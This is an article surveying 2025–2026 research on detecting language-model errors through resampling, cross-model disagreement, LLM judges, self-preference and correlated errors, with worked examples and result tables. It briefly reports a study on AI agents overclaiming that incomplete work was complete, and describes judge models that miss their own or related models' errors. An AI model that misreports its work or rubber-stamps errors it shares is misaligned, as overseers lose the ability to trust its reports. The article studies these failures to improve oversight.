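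### Confident agreement on dangerous answers

A self-consistent error matters most when someone may act on it. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to significant harm, delay or mismanagement if a clinician acted on them. The researchers sampled up to 20 answers per question and measured confidence by how closely the answers agreed, with 100% meaning that they all chose the same option.

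Without any reference material, the models' average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors, which leaves little room for a threshold between them. The models made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions, and on 8.0% of questions they made one with at least 80% confidence. A rule that trusted answers at that level would have let through about two-thirds of the high-risk errors. More accurate models were, if anything, more confident when they were wrong.

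In a test with eight of the models, voting by taking the most common answer instead of a single one raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Giving the models short notes written by clinicians cut high-risk errors much more, from 12.0% to 2.6% across all 34 models. But the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the notes, so this result shows the most that good evidence could do and is not a check anyone could use in practice. Even with the notes, average confidence on the remaining high-risk errors was 85.4%.

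### Adding a second model's answers

In an example from Gorbett and Jana, the open model Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941, and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns "1942" a low probability. Their method needs access to the second model's token probabilities. A user without that access can make a similar check by asking a second model the same question and comparing the answers.

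This works only if the second model does not make the same error. The 9.6% rate of shared errors given earlier excludes questions on which the second model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the same wrong answer in only some of its samples. A single answer from Llama would therefore probably match the error somewhat more often than that.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how much a second model could add, starting with the limit of resampling alone. With ten samples at T = 1, a program can score how strongly each sample implies each of the others, which gives a ten-by-ten table. Semantic entropy and similar methods each reduce this table to one number in a different way. The researchers trained a neural network on questions with known answers to find the best way, and treated its AUROC as an approximate ceiling. The best existing method came close to this ceiling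 in each setting they tried.

This suggests that a more sophisticated formula for comparing samples would help little. The estimate is approximate, since a different network or more training data might find patterns that this one missed. It also comes from older models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The team then added a table comparing the first model's samples with ten from a second model, which raised the ceiling. A weighted average of the disagreement within the first model and the disagreement between the two came close to the new ceiling. In a practical version with Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUROC rose by up to about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. Even a weaker second model sometimes helped. These comparisons carry information about correctness because, if the second model were always right, the share of the first model's samples that matched it would equal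 the share that was correct. A second model that makes mistakes gives a noisier measure of that share.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues propose consulting the second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately. They accept answers with close agreement and reject those with very little. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, object that this rule accepts confident errors without a second opinion. They pooled ten tasks and examined the 5% of answers on which the model's own samples agreed most closely. Other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers in this group than with the correct ones. The objection seems right if the concern is self-consistent errors, because further resampling can't help in these cases. The results from Xue's team also support it,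 since they had to consult the second model on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models. Average AUROC rose on every task, by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. Extra samples cannot explain the gains, because both totals were ten. The gains were smaller on tasks with many acceptable answers. On summaries, disagreement between models predicted errors poorly, because two good summaries of the same article can differ greatly.

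### Comparing sentence by sentence

A long answer can be right in most places and wrong in one. FINCH-ZK, a system that Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) of Amazon Web Services describe in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, compares answers one sentence at a time:

1. A program rewrites the question in several ways, for example by rephrasing it, breaking it into parts or asking for step-by-step reasoning.
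2. It sends the versions to several models and collects a set of samples, usually ten.
3. It splits the answer being checked into sentences.
4. A judge model compares each sentence with each sample. A sample that supports the sentence counts as 0, one that contradicts it as 1, and one that doesn't settle the matter as 0.5.
5. The program averages these values, with more weight for samples it considers more reliable, and flags the sentence if the average is high enough.

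If six of ten equally weighted samples contradict a sentence, two support it and two do neither, its score is 0.7. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport earned his doctorate at Brandeis University, but in one example a short biography placed it at the University of California, Berkeley. FINCH-ZK flagged that sentence and passed the other ten.

Goel and colleagues tested the system on FELM, a collection of 847 questions and responses in which people have marked the factual errors. The table gives rates for whole responses. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published figures.

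| Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, one model | 53.5% | 9.5% |
| FINCH-ZK, one model | 51.8% | 7.6% |
| FINCH-ZK, several models | 53.2% | 5.2% |
| FINCH-ZK, several models, Llama 4 Scout as judge | 80.5% | 15.3% |

Using several models reduced false alarms but hardly changed the catch rate, which should have risen more if the extra models were exposing many self-consistent errors. Changing the judge had a much larger effect, raising both rates. Many errors must therefore have been detectable from the samples even though the original judge missed them.

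FINCH-ZK can also rewrite the sentences it flags and then revise the whole response. On GPQA Diamond, this raised the share of correct final choices from 71.7% to 75.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 68.2% to 76.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. These are net gains of 8 and 17 correct answers out of 198 questions. Here the extra models did seem to matter, since Claude's score did not improve when every sample came from Claude.

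The paper also reports much larger gains in the accuracy of full responses, but a language model judged that accuracy. For Llama 4 Maverick, the judge had access to reference explanations and approved 90.9% of the revised responses, though only 76.8% made the right final choice. The judge therefore approved a response without the correct choice on at least 14% of the questions, so the share of correct final choices is the safer measure.

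### What a disagreement shows

If a question has only one correct answer and two models give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement does not show which. Suppose that a solver is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, a second model is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that they never give the same wrong answer. They will then disagree on 440 questions:

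- On 240, the solver is right and the second model is wrong.
- On 140, the second model is right and the solver is wrong.
- On 60, both are wrong.

The comparison catches all 200 of the solver's errors, but more than half of the flags are false alarms. In this simple case, the share of the solver's correct answers that are flagged equals the second model's error rate, 30%. Replacing the solver's answer with the second model's whenever they disagree would lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. A user therefore needs further evidence to settle each disagreement, such as a calculation or a reliable source.

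Models sometimes give the same wrong answer. When Wind's team combined three large open models, the majority answer was wrong on 29 of the 200 radiology questions. On 14 of those, all three models chose the same wrong option, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

When several answers can be correct, two models can disagree without either being wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats disagreement between models as a reason to look more closely, and agreement as only weak evidence of correctness. Its researchers found their first silent error in an accepted translation after they tried a second model to save money. The two models' outputs differed on one item, and the accepted translation turned out to be wrong.

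## Asking a different model to judge the answer

When two models disagree, the user still has to work out which one is right, if either is. The user can instead show the second model the first model's answer and ask whether it is correct.

### What the judge receives and how it decides

Lu and colleagues told the judge that it was a teacher evaluating a student. They gave it the question and the student's answer, and asked whether the facts were accurate, the reasoning was sound and the answer fully addressed the question. The judge wrote out its analysis before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

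A judge can sometimes check an answer without solving the problem, for example by substituting a number back into an equation. But Zhou and colleagues found from the judges' written reasoning that judges often solve the problem anyway and compare the results. This leads them to reject correct answers when their own solutions are wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections the researchers examined contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

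A judge that follows the proposed solution step by step risks accepting its flaws. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues had models judge proofs of competition problems. Some judges repeated a faulty argument and endorsed it. Others filled a gap in the proof with their own argument and then accepted the proof. One of the team's prompts makes use of this gap-filling by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repairs are more than trivial.

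When the judge rejects an answer, users can look into it themselves. A program can also discard rejected answers and sample the solver again until the judge accepts one, or show the judge several candidates and have it choose.

### Verifier gain

A judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to how much the judge helps. Lu's team instead uses verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts minus the solver's accuracy without a judge.

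In the example with 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, the original judge catches 60% of the errors and has a gain of 10 points. Another judge that shares most of the solver's errors might catch only 20% of the wrong answers, with the same false alarm rate of 10%. It would accept 720 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers would be 81.8%, a gain of 1.8 points.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy among accepted answers | Gain |
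|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of errors | 84% | 90% | 10 points |
| Catches 20% of errors | 76% | 81.8% | 1.8 points |
| Accepts everything | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The judge that accepts every answer catches no errors, yet it has higher accuracy than the judge that catches a fifth of them. Its accuracy rises with a better solver, because more of the answers it accepts are correct.

Verifier gain also estimates how much a solver would improve if a program kept resampling until the judge accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 solver-judge pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

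The estimate assumes that the solver has some chance of getting each problem right. If the 200 errors in the example are self-consistent, resampling produces the same wrong answers until the judge accepts one or the attempts run out. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions stays at 80%, even though 90% of the answers the first judge accepted in the first round were correct. The judge is still useful for withholding answers.

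### The same model, its family and other families

Lu's study covers 37 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its nine problem sets include mathematics, logic puzzles, science questions and general knowledge. In the main comparison, 21 models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (a larger Llama judging a smaller one, for example), and answers from models in other families.

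Gains were smallest when models judged themselves, somewhat larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate judges overall. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families than weaker judges did, but more from themselves and their own family. Lu's team also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

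The best solvers gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. One plausible reason is that they already check their work while solving and have found the errors they can find, so a second look adds little. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, the presence of such a phrase doesn't show that the model carried out a useful check.

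A comparison of Qwen models before and after their later training, which includes training to reason, also supports using a judge from a different model family. The training raised Qwen3's accuracy at solving problems by 35.4% on average and Qwen2.5's by 8.2%. In both families, it also made the models accept more of their own errors. It reduced the gain from self-judging and increased the gain from judging other families.

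The benefit of judging also depended on the type of task. Judging helped most on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Checking a Sudoku solution, for example, is much easier than finding one. Judging helped less on matrix multiplication, where checking the product takes about as much work as computing it, and on questions about science, social science and common sense, where the judge needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

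Some of the cross-family pairs in Lu's study are closely related models. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and the study counts versions of the same model from before and after later training as separate families. Including these pairs may make the benefit of an unrelated judge look smaller than it is.

The other problem biases the comparison in the opposite direction. When a strong model judges its own answers, all the errors come from a strong solver, but its cross-family average includes many weaker solvers. If weaker solvers make more obvious errors, part of the apparent benefit of changing families comes from those errors being easier to catch.

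### Harder problems and stronger solvers

Zhou's experiments show that this second problem is serious. They used 15 models, each as both solver and judge, on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the mathematical errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. Some of that drop could be because the judge and solver are both Qwen models, but nearly all the judges did worse on stronger solvers. Weak solvers' errors are easier to catch because their answers often contain contradictions, whereas a strong solver is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

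Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers as problems became easier, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. A more capable judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, while on the hardest problems even good solvers judged answers poorly.

Having a different model judge the answers helps weak and mid-level models most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

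Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found the same effect of solver strength with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On school mathematics problems, it caught 88% of the errors made by a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 45% of those made by one with 14 billion. On harder problems, GPT-4o-mini caught 58% of the errors made by a seven-billion-parameter solver, while the stronger GPT-4.1 caught about 95%.

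Rajput and his co-authors object that GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. This matters if every rejection sends the question to an expensive model. But their figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected only about 15% of the correct answers, and that about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 61% of all answers. That is an excellent result for most purposes, although it comes from a single run with one solver.

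Their work also shows the danger of using a judge to estimate its own success. In a system that kept retraining its solver on corrected answers, the judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the answers that reached users ranged from 14% to 32%.

### Tests on frontier models

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested recent commercial models with a more elaborate procedure. The solver gives an answer, three to five separate supporting claims, and a short explanation. The judge can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. If challenged, the solver must defend or revise its answer. The researchers trust an answer only if the judge accepts it and the solver never changed it.

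The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The gains, catch rates and false alarm rates are calculated from the published figures, with every untrusted answer counted as a rejection.

| Test | Solver | Judge | Solver's accuracy | Gain | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Itself | 78.8% | 5.1 | 52% | 33% |
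| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.8% | 7.4 | 48% | 16% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8% | 19.8 | 95% | 46% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 2.9 | 73% | 42% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro | 92.9% | 4.4 | 71% | 22% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 13.4 | 61% | 32% |
| HLE | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 1.4 | 35% | 31% |
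| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | −4.9 | 67% | 77% |

Sonnet caught about as many of its own errors as Haiku did, but it rejected twice the share of correct answers. The comparison isn't clean, because Sonnet both answered and judged within a single response. The largest gain came from two models in the same family, so a judge from another family is not always necessary. GPT-5.4-mini was very strict, rejecting nearly half of the correct answers. When judging Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, GPT-5.5-pro produced fewer false alarms than Flash-Lite, but the GPT-5.5-pro version allowed up to six attempts and used about 29 model calls per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 11 to 14 errors in each of these tests, so the rates at which they were caught are very uncertain.

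On HLE, Haiku did worse than chance. It rejected a larger share of Sonnet's correct answers than of its wrong ones, so the answers it accepted were less accurate than the full set. The researchers suggest that Haiku challenges claims it vaguely recognizes and accepts those it cannot evaluate. A user without an answer key would have no direct way to notice the drop in accuracy.

A stricter prompt, which required Haiku to challenge Sonnet at least once before accepting its answer, raised the gain on GPQA from 7.4 to 10.1 points. With this prompt, Haiku also rejected Sonnet's answer on eight of the 12 questions where Sonnet had given the same wrong answer in all eight samples of a separate test.

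The judging procedure can matter more than the choice of model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared several procedures for judging the work of AI agents. It scored them by F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right and has a maximum of 1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across procedures. With the best procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The high-scoring procedures had the judge read far more material than the low-scoring ones.

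Naik and colleagues also found that the prompt had a large effect when they compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as judges of proofs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct proofs accepted. Averaged over three prompts, it ranged from 76.6% for the weakest judge to 87.7% for the best. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. But one strict, step-by-step prompt made the judges reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. On one set of proofs, the small model Qwen3.5-35B improved from 75.5% to 85.2% when they combined 12 of its verdicts from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the verdicts were favourable.

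### Choosing among candidates

A judge that chooses well among several answers may just be better than the solver at solving the problem. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving by also asking the judge to answer without seeing the candidate answers. Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos, eight times each. A majority vote was right on 58.9% of the questions, and at least one of the eight answers was right on 78.8%, so a perfect judge could have beaten the majority vote by about 20 percentage points.

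OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% when it answered alone and 62.0% when it rewatched the videos and chose among the candidates. This beat the vote but recovered only about three of the 20 points, and the lead was no longer statistically significant under stricter scoring. Phi-3.5, a much weaker judge, rose from 32.5% alone to 51.8% with the candidates, which was still worse than the vote.

When Qwen3.5-27B judged its own candidates, it matched the majority vote almost exactly. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 2.8 points when it judged Qwen's answers and by 0.8 when it judged its own. This fits Lu's finding about self-judging, though the differences are small.

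On another set of videos, Muse's choices were right 87.2% of the time, against 79.2% for the vote. Muse did about one point better still when it answered the questions directly, so the gain over the vote doesn't show that judging helped. On a third set, the vote was right 91.0% of the time, and having Muse choose lowered accuracy to 87.8%. Before using a model to judge answers, a user should test how well it answers the questions alone.

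Small models have particular trouble with this kind of choice. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave judges 32 attempts at each command-line task. The small models could produce successful attempts, but they were substantially worse than the larger GLM-5.2 at picking out the successful ones.

### Why models accept their own errors

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. The preference is often justified, because a model that solves problems well gives better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used problems with known answers to separate justified from harmful cases. Eleven models each compared their own responses with those of seven others, without being told which model had written which response. The researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time.

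Qwen2.5-72B compared its own responses to competition mathematics problems with another model's. When it preferred its own and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases. Stronger models were more likely to make this mistake when their own response was wrong, though they were wrong less often. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

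A model can favour its own answer even when it doesn't recognize the writing as its own. If a faulty step led it to an answer of 12, it may repeat that step when checking, get 12 again, and reject a correct answer of 15.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that such repeated mistakes are common. They gave six small open models questions about medical images and had every model judge the wrong answers of all six. Each judgment used a fresh context that did not identify which model had produced the answer. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing the solvers' errors were, which avoids the problem with Lu's averages.

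All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a judge that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the proposed answer from the judge would therefore leave most of these errors undetected.

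A narrower question was better at separating wrong acceptances from correct ones, though it still reversed many correct ones. In one experiment, Jin's team compared the proposed answer with a second attempt and identified the smallest visible difference between them, such as whether a finding was on the left or the right. The model then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones.

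Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference, but the two models may still share some mistakes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same wrong statements more often than expected by chance.

### Asking the same judge again

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same 50 pairs of responses ten times at temperature 0. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a temperature of 1 and found that judges were perfectly consistent on many questions and close to random on a few. An average rate of disagreement therefore hides the cases that matter most to a user, which are probably the ones that are hard for the judge.

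Newer models can be very consistent judges. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether each of 774 reports by AI agents had admitted that the agent's work was incomplete. The eight verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Naik's team found that smaller models varied more than frontier models when they judged the same proof three times, and that more reasoning made all the judges more consistent.

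A judge model can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) repeated comparisons between two responses and swapped the order of the responses. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, individual verdicts from the small model Qwen3-8B matched its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 36.7% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as repeatable, at 98.6%, but swapping changed only 2.2% of its verdicts.

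Asking the judge for its verdict several times can average out random variation, just as resampling an answer can, but it cannot remove a consistent bias toward the response shown first or a mistake that the judge and the solver both make.

### When self-judging is useful

Self-judging can still give a useful confidence score. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions. Each model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest average probability per token. The same model then judged that answer, with P(True) as the score.

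On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.886 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.555 for the model's original probability for the answer. A user who kept only the answers with the highest self-judging scores could get answers to 46.3% of the questions with an error rate of 10%.

Results were much worse on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B's self-judging score fell to 0.667, and TinyLlama scored 0.363, which is worse than guessing. A model that gives a misconception as its answer may also judge it correct, which could explain the lower scores, though the two tests differ in other ways. A score based on the total probability of each option, which needs no second pass, reached 0.742 for Qwen on TruthfulQA and 0.753 on ARC-Challenge.

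The success on ARC-Challenge may come partly from how the program selected answers. Averaging over tokens can favour an option because of its wording, and the model may then easily judge that option wrong. Self-judging would help less if the model had reasoned before answering, as Lu's solvers did.

Gorbett and Jana's trivia results showed that a second model's uncertainty can be less informative than the solver's own, even when the second model is slightly more accurate. Llama-3-8B was slightly more accurate than Qwen-7B, but its uncertainty on reading Qwen's answers had an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.823 for Qwen's own uncertainty. When Mistral-7B checked OLMo-7B, which was much less accurate, its uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.774 for OLMo's own.

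Training can make a model better at judging its own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. The training rewarded correct verdicts and used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not succeed by accepting every solution. The training required an answer key, but the trained model could judge solutions without one.

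The researchers then had the models judge another model's solutions. The table compares the judging models' accuracy before training, after ordinary training to solve problems, and after training to judge.

| Model | Before | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

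The two smaller models became clearly better judges after being trained to judge, but training them to solve problems did not improve their judging overall. For the largest model, the two kinds of training helped almost equally. The advantage of training to judge may therefore shrink as models get larger, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

The trained models' verdicts could also improve a majority vote. For the smallest model, adding its own verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on a set of 500 competition problems and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a harder set. Without the special training, adding the verdicts made almost no difference on the first set and lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 10.7% on a set of science and mathematics problems.

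## Mistakes that models share, and panels of judges

A second model is least useful on the questions that it gets wrong in the same way as the solver. Suppose that a solver and a second model each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If their errors are correlated, the overlap is larger. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ, the share of questions that both models get wrong is

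p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 with equal error rates means the models err on exactly the same questions. At ρ = 0.4 the formula gives 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4%, so the second model is wrong on just over half of the questions the solver gets wrong.

The two models may still give different wrong answers, in which case comparing them exposes the error. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the second model repeats the solver's wrong answer on 0.6 × 10.4% = 6.2% of all questions, or about 31% of the solver's errors. If the errors were independent and each model picked at random among three wrong options, that share would be under 7%.

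The inputs to this example come from different datasets. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation close to 0.4 among models classifying pairs of sentences. The 60% comes from multiple-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The 31% shows how the two quantities combine and was not measured on any real pair of models.

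### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues used models' published answers from two leaderboards. One belongs to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and most of its questions have ten options. The other is Stanford's Helm, whose questions have four. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

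| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance would predict. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models, so a user could have taken them for independent checkers.

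The chance rates in the table assume that all wrong options are equally attractive. Some are more plausible than others, so two models can choose the same wrong option more often than those rates predict without being especially similar. Whatever the reason for the match, comparing the two answers won't reveal the error.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which characteristics go with matching errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 points. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the analysis accounted for these characteristics. On Hugging Face, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Helm, the difference was about 13 points.

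Faulty answer keys may explain some of the trend with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two good models may both give the correct answer, which the analysis counts as a shared error.

The researchers then graded the other models using one model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because some of their wrong answers matched the judge's. The inflation was often greater for models from the same developer as the judge. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because they lost credit when they were right and the judge was wrong.

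### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To measure similarity beyond this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs.
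2. Calculate how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has m options, then c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).
3. Divide the excess agreement by the largest excess possible: CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, its chosen option counts as having a probability of 1.

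If each question in the opening example has four options, independent models with 80% accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3% of questions. The two correlated models in the example are both right on 70.4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6.2%, so they agree on 76.6%. Their CAPA is (0.766 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.33.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

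Across the judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models both resemble capable judges and deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were all statistically significant. The bias therefore extends beyond a judge's own answers and those of models in its family, probably because a judge more readily accepts an error it would have made itself.

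The paper also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which is consistent with the leaderboard results. CAPA's second step spreads each model's errors evenly over the wrong options, which is the weakness mentioned above. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a different baseline. For each question, they use the answers of all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers would match by chance, so a tempting wrong option raises the expected rate.

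### Choosing a model that errs differently

In a study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted the same false claim. The study had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true, and read their verdicts from their internal activity with probes, the small trained classifiers described earlier. Errors were less correlated between families than within them, at 0.26 against 0.36. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower between families, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of probe it was slightly higher, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

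The formula at the start of this section shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions that both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the second model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 6.3%. A more accurate checker is therefore often a better choice than one that is merely unrelated to the solver, although its errors may be more correlated with those of a strong solver.

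Using a judge from a different model family may matter more when the judge reads a solution it could have written itself, as in Lu's experiments on verifier gain. In the experiment with fixed claims, neither model had written the claims. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a user would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the two come from different families.

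Tieman and Markou offer a way to compare models without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, since texts that share patterns compress well together. They also shuffled the characters in each response to remove the similarity due to length and character frequencies alone.

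Pairs of models whose responses had less structure in common gave fewer matching wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared errors. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for structural diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

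Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges that work differently are more likely to make different mistakes. In September and October 2026, they tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of permitted answers and writes no text. They compared each with fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at rating essays, dialogue and chatbot replies against written criteria.

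On the 84 graded ratings where Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven datasets, the language models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often the models gave that rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. The Decider's rate was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

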